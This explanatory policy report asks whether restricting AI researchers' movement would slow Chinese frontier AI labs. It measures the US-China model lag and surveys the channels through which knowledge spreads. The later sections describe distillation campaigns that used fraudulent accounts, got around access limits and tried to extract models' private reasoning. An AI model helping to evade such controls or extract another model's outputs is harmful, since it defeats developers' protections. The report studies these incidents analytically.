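# Would limiting the movement of researchers slow a rival's frontier AI progress?

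## What does it mean to slow a rival by limiting the movement of researchers?

The governments of the United States and China limit where artificial intelligence (AI) researchers may study, work and travel, partly to keep technical know-how from each other. In September 2026, for instance, Beijing introduced exit bans for people it regards as a danger to the country's industry or technology (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). American companies currently build the strongest AI models and Chinese companies follow, so the practical question is whether reducing the movement of researchers between American and Chinese labs would delay the Chinese labs in reaching each new level of capability, and by how long.

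A delay is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened. Any answer therefore rests on an estimate of how much a following lab depends on people who have worked at a leading one, compared with everything else it depends on.

### What a lab needs, and what it needs to know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute (the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models), a lot of data, money to pay for both, methods for turning them into a working model, and staff skilled enough to apply those methods. Limits on the movement of researchers mainly affect a lab's access to methods and staff.

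How much that matters depends on what is holding the follower back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, ranks compute first and calls talent, data and better algorithms irrelevant where compute is insufficient. It also says Chinese labs have world-class talent. Anthropic, an American AI company, competes with those labs and wants tighter controls on chips, so it has a stake in this ranking. But Chan, testifying before the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, also described Chinese companies as short of compute and capital, and relying on algorithmic and engineering solutions to keep pace.

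Chinese labs' short supply of chips could make the movement of researchers matter less or more. If chips are the bottleneck, a few more or fewer experienced hires would change little. But if these labs use clever methods to stretch their supply, losing a source of methods could hurt them more than it would hurt a lab with plenty of chips. The effect depends largely on whether they learn those methods from American labs or develop them themselves.

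Codified knowledge is know-how recorded in papers, code, documents or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so that others can use it without meeting the people who produced it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down and often cannot write down fully. For example, an engineer who has watched many training runs fail may sense from an odd bump in a graph that another is about to fail, but be unable to give a rule for it. According to the economics paper *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), people usually need some tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions. So a lab with one person who has done the work before may get far more out of published papers than a lab without one.

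A channel is a route by which knowledge passes from one lab or country to another. A Chinese lab uses one channel when it hires an engineer from an American lab, and another when it trains a model on the outputs of an American model, which is called distillation. Tacit knowledge travels largely through job moves. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research which found that firms gained technological know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed employers, and that restrictions on mobility affected how much firms could absorb from outside. In AI, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had drawn much of its talent from Google Brain.

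Those last moves were between American employers, though, and not all of a new hire's knowledge transfers. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that even skilled AI workers may struggle to adapt what they know to a new firm, because much of it concerns one firm's users and routines. Its example is Netflix, where good modelling is of limited use without understanding how viewers behave. This probably applies less to frontier labs, since training a large language model poses similar problems at any of them.

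A mobility control is any rule that limits where researchers may study, work or travel, or whether they may change employer. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported in *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* that China now requires people on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official permission before they leave the country. That rule is an exit control because it governs departure.

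All these rules are meant to change the lag, the time between a leading lab reaching a level of capability and a following lab reaching the same level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He counted back from November 4, 2026, the day the model's weights became public, to the release of the first publicly available proprietary model with a score at least as high. That was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. On December 3 the same comparison gave 93 days, because another 29 days had passed and Kimi was still the best model with open weights (weights that anyone may download and run).

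So the figure depends on when it is measured and on which models are public, since labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. A single score also hides differences between skills. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a claimed lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. The same questions apply to a claimed delay.

### Three effects that can work against each other

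Limiting the movement of researchers might stop know-how from leaving, deny a rival skilled staff, or keep a country's own staff at home. Governments tend to want all three at once. When Beijing reportedly advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States, The Decoder listed the concerns as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent. Stopping know-how from leaving reduces what the rival learns from outside, while denying it staff slows its own research. Keeping staff at home protects the pace of research in the country that makes the rule. A single rule can help with one of these aims and harm another.

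If the United States refuses a visa to a young Chinese researcher who has applied to work at an American lab, that researcher will never see the lab's code or sit in on its meetings, so no secrets leave by that route. But the researcher is then free to spend a career at a Chinese lab. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, find that the United States has kept most of the top Chinese researchers already there, but that a larger share of talented Chinese researchers now seems to stay in China from the start. They stress that the data is limited, and it does not show that visa rules are the cause.

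A work permit could instead admit the same researcher on condition of staying for five years. The Chinese lab would go without a good engineer for that time, which is what a policy of denying it staff would aim to achieve. Meanwhile, the engineer would learn how an American lab trains its models. If the engineer went home in the sixth year, the Chinese lab would get back someone who knows much more than the person it lost.

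Exit controls keep today's senior staff at home, but they may also push out students and junior engineers, who can see that they will face the same restrictions if they do well. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), close relatives of some Chinese executives in AI and chips now also need permission to travel, and the policy may force people with global ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Those who leave before the rule applies to them are away from Chinese labs for longer than they would have been on a conference trip.

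Chinese labs are behind American ones, so knowledge that passes between the two countries should on balance help the Chinese labs more. An exit control that stops a DeepSeek engineer from spending two years in California, or even a week talking to people there, may protect Chinese secrets, but it also closes a channel through which American know-how could have reached China. Beijing could therefore set its own labs further behind without Washington doing anything.

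### Why today's lag is not a ceiling

Chinese labs have been seven months behind American labs on average since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. That lag already reflects whatever they learn from American labs, so what they learn could be worth more than seven months of progress. Similarly, a cyclist riding two metres behind another, in the slipstream, might be a kilometre behind without it.

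*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a leading and a following country. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through what it picks up from the leader. Each month it picks up a fixed share of the gap between them, since a lab far behind has more to learn from the leader than a lab just behind.

Some invented numbers show what follows from this. Let the leader advance one step a month. The follower manages 0.4 of a step by itself and also picks up a tenth of the gap each month. The gap then settles at six steps, because a tenth of six is exactly the 0.6 that the follower lacks, and the lag is six months. The three effects of a control each move this resting point:

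| What the control changes | New resting gap | New lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 steps | 6 months |
| Less know-how leaves: the follower picks up 7.5% of the gap a month instead of 10% | 8 steps | 8 months |
| The rival has fewer skilled staff: its own research falls from 0.4 to 0.3 of a step | 7 steps | 7 months |
| The leader loses staff by its own rule: its pace falls from 1 step to 0.9 | 5 steps | about 5.6 months |

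Reducing the outflow of know-how adds a one-off delay of two months. The delay builds up slowly, reaching about 1.2 months in the first year. Once it has fully built up, the follower's total lag stays at eight months however long the control lasts, so it reaches each level two months later than it would have without the control.

The lead would keep growing only under a stronger restriction. If every channel closed, the follower would have only its own 0.4 of a step each month. It would fall behind by another 0.6 of a month each month, leaving it about 13 months behind after one year and 20 after two. The lag would keep growing as long as the follower's own research was slower than the leader's. If its own research were as fast, closing every channel would leave the lag unchanged.

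It is hard to estimate how slowly Chinese labs would progress on their own. In Gan's illustration, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, so the follower would be very slow once that flow stopped. Nobody has measured that share. It follows from assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, and both assumptions are borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a simpler version of the model, assuming a lag of eight months instead of six lowers the share from 80 percent to 58. The model also uses a single term for everything the follower learns from the leader, but limiting the movement of researchers would affect only the knowledge that travels with people.

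A one-off delay could still grow if the leader used the time well. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds because a lab with more chips runs more experiments, finds more improvements, and increasingly uses its models to help build the next ones. A lab that built a useful AI research assistant some months early might speed up in the same way. It is unclear whether a few departures or refused visas could start this process.

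### What "nothing", "months" and "years" would mean

Limiting the movement of researchers may not slow the rival at all, if it gets the same know-how by another route or has already worked it out. Substitution, the extent to which other channels make up for the closed one, would then be complete, and the country imposing the limits would bear their drawbacks without gaining any time. The limits could even speed the rival up, if the researchers turned away helped its labs more than the secrets they would have learned. A delay of a few weeks would also not show up in the data, because the lag in Epoch AI's figures has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

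A delay of months amounts to roughly one model version. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and Epoch AI compares the capability gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is modest for most users but matters more in computer security, where defenders can use a head start to fix flaws before an attacker has an equally good tool. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit such flaws, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

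The leader could also use the months to slow down. In Gan's scenario, a leader six months ahead can halt for 12 months before the follower catches up, because the follower has less and less to pick up as it gets closer. Months are a poor unit over long periods, though, because progress in the scenario speeds up. Going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed, and the last three months cover half the distance, so a three-month delay near the end would matter far more than one at the start.

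A delay of years would leave China whole generations of models behind the United States. Anthropic thinks an American lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028. China would then not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to set rules for the technology. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay in the ChinAI newsletter, calls Anthropic's paper confident opinion without a basis in fact. Anthropic expects the extra time to come from cutting off smuggled and offshore chips and stopping distillation, and it does not propose limits on researchers. Such limits could delay China by years on their own only if Chinese labs got most of what they learn from American labs through the movement of people and could find no other way to learn it.

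## How far do Chinese labs trail American ones?

Estimates from 2026 put Chinese labs anywhere from a couple of weeks to about eight months behind American ones. The estimates vary partly because Chinese labs release stronger models every few months, and each release changes the gap. Analysts also disagree about the same model. One estimate put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, two months behind, while another put it eight months behind.

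### How to count the months

An analyst measures the lag by counting back to the first leading model that scored at least as high as the follower, as in the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka took the scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi's lag rose from 64 days at release to 93 on December 3, and it will grow by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out.

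A lab's lag is therefore shortest on the day it releases a model, and it grows until the next release. Suppose Moonshot releases its next model six months after its last one, and is again 64 days behind. The lag will have grown to about eight months by the day before that release, and will have averaged about five months over the period. An analyst who measures the lag at launch would report two months and one who averages it would report five, even if they agree on how good the models are.

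Small differences in score can also produce large differences in the measured lag, because the best American score rises in jumps. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index on April 7, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 thirteen days after GLM-5.1, and it scored 151.6. The first American model in the data to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the lag was five months. A gain of less than two points cut the lag by three months, yet the margin of error for GLM-5.1 alone runs from 147.6 to 157.1.

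One way to estimate the gap is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure how far apart in time the lines are. The blogger scaling01 prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) because it shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but concedes that it can hide a sudden break in the trend. If a Chinese lab leapt forward, the line would barely move until several more models reached a similar level.

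Averages over many models are steadier than any single comparison. Epoch AI's seven-month average is the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, while its four-month average for 2026 is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones from any country. The two are easy to confuse because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's count. The four-month figure is a fair stand-in for the Chinese lag, but it leaves out Chinese models that companies offer only as a service, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

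### One model, several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 16, 2026. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag on two indexes, and Raschka later measured it on a third:

| How the analyst measured Kimi K3 | Months behind |
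|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights appeared | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's index, trend lines | 6.1 |

The shortest and longest estimates of the lag differ largely because they use different indexes. Agentic tasks (multi-step work with software tools) and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is good at coding. Epoch AI's index adjusts for how hard each test is and how sharply it separates models. scaling01 therefore treats the Intelligence Index as a guide to everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's index as a guide to general capability. That seems reasonable, though the blogger calculated Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index from the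 few results then available, getting 155.5 with a margin from 153.9 to 158.2.

The figures in the table all give the age of the American models when Kimi K3 matched them. Another way to measure the lag is to forecast how long China will need to match today's best American model. In July, this forecast lag was longer than those in the table. The Chinese trend line would reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai gave lags of a little under nine months.

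Kimi K3.1 Pro offers an early check on that forecast. By November 4, seven months after the Mythos announcement, it had passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. That was sooner than any of the central forecasts, given that scaling01 rated Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview. The check is loose because the forecasts used Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K3 had looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's indexes.

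The claim that the lag has nearly vanished also dates from Kimi K3's release. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the lag at a couple of weeks and cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that China had caught up. Kimi K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, but it ranked below both on the Intelligence Index, so those intervals don't measure its lag. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* puts the lag at four months or more, with six as the median guess.

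### Public and private tests

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. But according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's published scores put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In its own tests, CAISI found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

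CAISI's method resembles the way examiners compare students who have taken different exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is one half when capability equals difficulty. CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. So Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek's odds, and GPT-5.5 had more than ten times.

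A few tests do most of the work in that result. DeepSeek V4 took nine. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of them (three in mathematics and one in science) and came within five percentage points on two more. It did much worse on the other three:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
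| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, and the security test and the puzzles are each the only test in their field. These three tests therefore carry half the total weight of the nine tests. If they had less weight, DeepSeek V4 would look closer to Opus 4.6. But the three mathematics tests barely distinguish between strong models any more. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored at least 90 percent on all of them.

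The main objection to private tests is that outsiders cannot rerun them to check the results. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not yet described it in detail when it published the result. The agency also belongs to a government that is competing with China, and it estimated DeepSeek's score on the security test from a sample of the tasks.

But secrecy also makes such tests useful. Once questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to them. Training on the outputs of American models may raise scores on familiar tests in a similar way. CAISI also took some precautions against bias. It committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up.

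The same pattern appears beyond DeepSeek V4. Across 17 benchmarks, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Counting only Chinese open-weight models changes little. Some of the wider gap on private questions may come from how testers run the models. To keep their questions secret, they often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy scores lower than the original. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting DeepSeek V4 itself on rented chips.

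Private tests do not always favour American models. Kimi K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a private set of long office tasks run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Leaked questions cannot explain that result. Kimi K3 may have been closer to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 was, or Chinese labs may be closer in office work than in computer security and abstract puzzles.

### Differences between skills

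Kimi K3 was ahead of every American model at one task and far behind at others. The Decoder reported that it scored 1,679 in blind comparisons of web page code, against 1,631 for Fable 5, and became the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. It solved about 39 percent of the problems on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent. According to scaling01, its FrontierMath results were still behind those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old by then.

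Moonshot's choice of benchmarks favored Kimi K3. Of the 35 it published, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested computer security, biology or very long documents. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but beat Fable 5 on only 12. It matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. A lab short of chips could use that skill to run more experiments on the ones it has.

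The gap was much larger in computer security. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

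In a second test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

UK AISI and CAISI do not convert these results into months, and the steps of an attack do not all represent the same amount of progress. The evidence is also thinner than for DeepSeek V4, because Moonshot's hosting of Kimi K3 limited the testers to a few evaluations. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure full ability, so an ordinary customer would have found those models less helpful for an attack. Even so, the difference is far larger than a lag of one to three months would suggest. For a government worried mainly about cyberattacks, the general indexes probably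 make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every estimate so far compares models that outsiders could test, but American labs have stronger ones that they have not released. In January 2026 Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, said the gap might actually be widening for this reason (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). His remark deserves some weight because a Chinese lab would normally prefer to sound close to the frontier, but he had no access to the unreleased American models either.

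Mythos Preview gives an idea of the size of the error. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced it on April 7 for selected organisations, and released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the general public on June 9. A Chinese model that matches Fable 5 is therefore 105 days further behind if the lag is counted from staff access rather than public release. That difference is longer than the whole lag Raschka found in December.

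This is probably near the high end, because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back over its hacking ability. Chinese labs also finish their models some time before releasing them. The right correction is therefore the difference between the American and Chinese delays, but nobody outside the labs knows how long the Chinese delay is. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in American labs might account for about a month of the difference.

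A lab's unreleased models matter more than its released ones for limits on researchers' movement, because an engineer who leaves Anthropic or OpenAI may know how the company built a model that no rival can yet query.

### What a month is worth

A month of lag leaves a larger gap in ability when AI is improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of a model m months behind is shorter by a factor of 2^(m/3.6), which is about 3.8 for seven months and 1.8 for three. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a model seven months behind would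 have a time horizon of about seven hours, and a model three months behind about 15.

The factor depends on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) had estimated it at 131 days since 2023, or 4.3 months, in which case the factor for seven months would be 3.1. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an error of that size would put the factor for seven months between about 3.4 and 4.5. The horizons were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if all are off by the same factor, the comparison between two models does not change.

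Time horizons may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam finds that the exaggeration is growing, since OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If so, it does not cancel out when comparing two models, and a month of lag makes less difference in real work than the factors of 1.8 and 3.8 imply.

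The conversion also assumes that American and Chinese models follow the same trend some months apart, which may not be true. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted separate trends to METR's data and found a lag of 4.4 months, with horizons doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in a little under a year. But METR later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is faster than Mozilla's figure for open models. If closed models keep up that pace, the difference in horizons will slowly widen.

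### Is the lag shrinking?

Press reports of a shrinking gap often measure it by model scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent.

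A percentage gap in scores does not translate neatly into time. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 8 percent below the leading American model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on the Progress Index and 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo was 12 percent below and 177 days behind, so its score gap was 1.5 times as large but its lag was nearly twice as long. A single American release like Fable 5.2 can reopen a gap that had almost closed.

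Launch-day lags have fallen since early 2025, but from a high starting point. By Raschka's count, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro 64. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from 2024, was only 71 days behind. In the comparison across 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards. That comparison is older than Kimi K3, so it doesn't include the strongest evidence that Chinese labs are catching up.

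Faster progress could also shorten the lag in months without bringing Chinese models any closer in ability. According to METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a margin of error from 1.3 to three times. At twice the speed, a four-month lag represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before. Chinese labs could therefore have gone from seven or eight months behind to four while the gap in capability stayed the same. Keeping that gap from growing would still be an achievement, because they would have had to speed up as well.

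The lag may lengthen again in 2027. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai has missed its November date for its next flagship model, which may slip into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. With a year between releases, Moonshot's average lag would rise from about five months to eight, even if each new model were still only 64 days behind at launch. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly warns of a lag of up to nine months. Releases from other Chinese labs in between would keep the national lag lower.

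In December 2026, the best public Chinese models plausibly trail the best public American ones by three to eight months. The low end comes from Raschka's count, and the high end from CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 and the private benchmarks. The lag seems to be about five months for general ability, longer in computer security and hard mathematics, and little or none in some kinds of coding. Counting unreleased American models could add a few weeks to about three months. The lag in months has probably shrunk since 2025, but the gap in capability may have stayed about the same.

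The range shows how far Chinese labs trail with all the American help they now get. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China develops at home from what it derives from the United States, including smuggled chips, returning researchers and the outputs of American models. None of the measurements can separate the two, because a lab can reach the same test score either way.

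## How much reaches a rival without anyone moving?

Chinese labs would still learn a great deal from American ones even if researchers stopped moving between the two countries. They can read papers, download models, train on the outputs of American products and see what those products can do. They may also steal documents, and they can make discoveries independently. A lab that gets more in these ways loses less when a government stops researchers from moving.

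### Published papers

A paper describes a method and gives its equations, set-up and results. It usually leaves out the training data, much of the code and most of the attempts that failed. Papers spread quickly because AI researchers tend to post them online as soon as they finish them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and labs in any country could start using it immediately.

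Leading American labs now reveal much less about how they train their best models. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Chinese labs are about that far behind, so a method published that late may help them keep pace but not close the gap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, explains that much of the American companies' edge lies in training know-how, infrastructure and data, which they can protect as trade secrets. Chinese labs mostly publish their weights and many details of their methods, so American labs may now learn more from Chinese papers than Chinese labs learn from American ones.

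Two citation studies seem to disagree about how closely AI research in the United States and China is linked. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It found that American and Chinese researchers cite each other and write papers together less than they would if they chose foreign references and partners at random, and that the shortfall has grown since 2000. Joint papers and citations between the two countries increased, but so did both countries' output, which would have produced more links even under random choice. The study therefore compares the real links with randomised ones that keep each country's totals about the same. As a hypothetical example, if American papers received 30 percent of all cross-border citations, random citing would give them roughly 30 percent of China's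 foreign citations. A real share of 20 percent would then count as a weak link, however many citations that was.

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines about 877,000 American and 652,000 Chinese AI patents granted up to 2023 and finds little sign that the countries are separating. Chinese inventors draw heavily on recent American technology, while American inventors draw on Chinese technology more selectively, citing Chinese patents more often outside the core areas of AI than within them.

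Both findings can be true, since Chinese researchers can depend heavily on American work even if they cite it less than the size of the two countries would predict. The dependence matters more for a lab trying to catch up, because the lab needs to learn a useful method only once. Methods can also arrive through third countries. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Canada and Japan, among others, had built closer research ties with both China and the United States. But the data in both studies ends before DeepSeek-R1 and can't include what labs keep secret. Patent citations are also a rough guide, because examiners add some citations to work the inventor may never have read.

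### Open weights

A rival can download a finished model with open weights on the day of its release, then run it, study its design and train it further. The weights don't include the training data or a record of how the developers trained the model, so a lab that wants to build a larger one still needs its own data and training methods.

This channel used to run mainly from the United States to China. In 2023, for instance, the Chinese start-up 01.AI adopted the architecture of Meta's Llama for its Yi models, though it trained the weights itself. Lambert recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that researchers in both countries experimented on Llama when it was the best open model, and says that Alibaba's Qwen has since become the default. By February 2026, all the open models that had attracted wide attention over the previous year were Chinese.

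The best American open-weight model is now behind the best Chinese one, so a leading Chinese lab has little to gain from downloading it. Chinese labs therefore gain much less from American open weights than they did in the Llama years. That would change if an American company released the weights of one of its strongest models.

Open weights also spread knowledge within China. Chan notes that Z.ai and other labs have adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs for long texts. If one Chinese lab learns something from an American one, by whatever route, its published models and papers may pass it on to several others. A control that stops nine out of ten leaks might block much less than nine tenths of the knowledge.

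### Distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, by sending it many prompts and training another model on its answers.

Distillation transfers behaviour from a stronger model to a weaker one, such as a way of breaking up a problem or using a software tool. The stronger model can also write practice tasks for the weaker one and grade its attempts. But a rival can't learn from the stronger model's answers how its developers trained it, which experiments failed or how they kept thousands of chips working together. A lab also can't distil a model it can't query. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026), Chinese labs had made no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are closed to the general public.

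DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 includes a rare controlled comparison of two ways to train a fairly small Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters. When the model learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for success, it solved 47 percent of the problems on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. When it learned from R1's outputs instead, it solved 73 percent. Learning from a strong model clearly helps a weak one, but R1 was about 20 times larger than the Qwen model. The gain would probably be smaller for a lab whose own model was already nearly as capable as the one it learned from. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

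#### The accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 it told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

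Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September it published further counts and said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February:

| Lab | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
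|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none given | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | none given | over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none given | over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, and better detection may account for some of the increase. The numbers also come from one company, Anthropic, which uses them to argue for stricter chip controls. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, in some cases to particular researchers or senior staff, but outsiders cannot check most of the underlying records.

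Three US security agencies went further than the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of Chinese labs' development strategy. They accused six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

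OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the end of September, described an effort to extract the private reasoning of the company's models. The effort had begun by early July, and OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, presented this as an accusation against Moonshot itself, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence for the link.

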